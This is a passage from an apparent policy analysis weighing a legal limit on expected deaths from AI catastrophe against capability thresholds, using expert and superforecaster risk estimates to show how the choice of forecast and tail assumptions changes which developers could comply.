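By existing forecasts, no leading developer would meet that limit. The LEAP experts' main forecast implies about a 0.08% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills at least 830 million people, or at least 660,000 expected deaths a year. If ten developers were equally responsible, each would account for 66,000. The tournament superforecasters' estimate for extinction implies about 7,500 each, which is still 75 times the limit. The dispute over probability would affect the outcome only if the limit were between these two figures. With a limit of 20,000, for example, all ten developers could continue if the regulator used the superforecasters' estimate, but none could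 if it used the LEAP experts' forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also especially strong against a legal limit, because a company would lose its product over an estimate that nobody can verify. If companies made their own estimates, they would have a strong reason to choose methods that gave low ones. Tail shape would then matter again, because a developer could meet the limit or exceed it many times over, depending on which curve the regulator let it use. As the earlier comparison with cyber incidents showed, extending a steep curve from small incidents can give a probability of catastrophe thousands of times lower than the experts' forecasts.

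Under a limit on expected deaths, 100 certain deaths and a 1 in 83 million chance of extinction also count as equally bad. Martin and Pindyck's results suggest that a risk-averse society should give the rare disaster more weight. A regulator could do this by setting lower limits for larger disasters, but those limits are the hardest to check.

A fixed limit also leaves out benefits. A regulator that applied one limit to every system would have to either ignore the large difference that longer lives make in Jones's model or build an assumption about what AI will achieve into it.

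Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because evaluators can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not whether it has a 1 in 83 million chance of killing everyone. But a capability threshold still depends on an unstated judgement about probability. If a regulator that accepts 100 expected deaths a year bans a model because it could help someone kill a million people, it is assuming that the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 10,000 a year. A company that thinks the chance is 1 in a million will consider the ban far too strict. A numerical limit would not settle that disagreement, but it would make clear that the two sides disagree about the probability of an attack.
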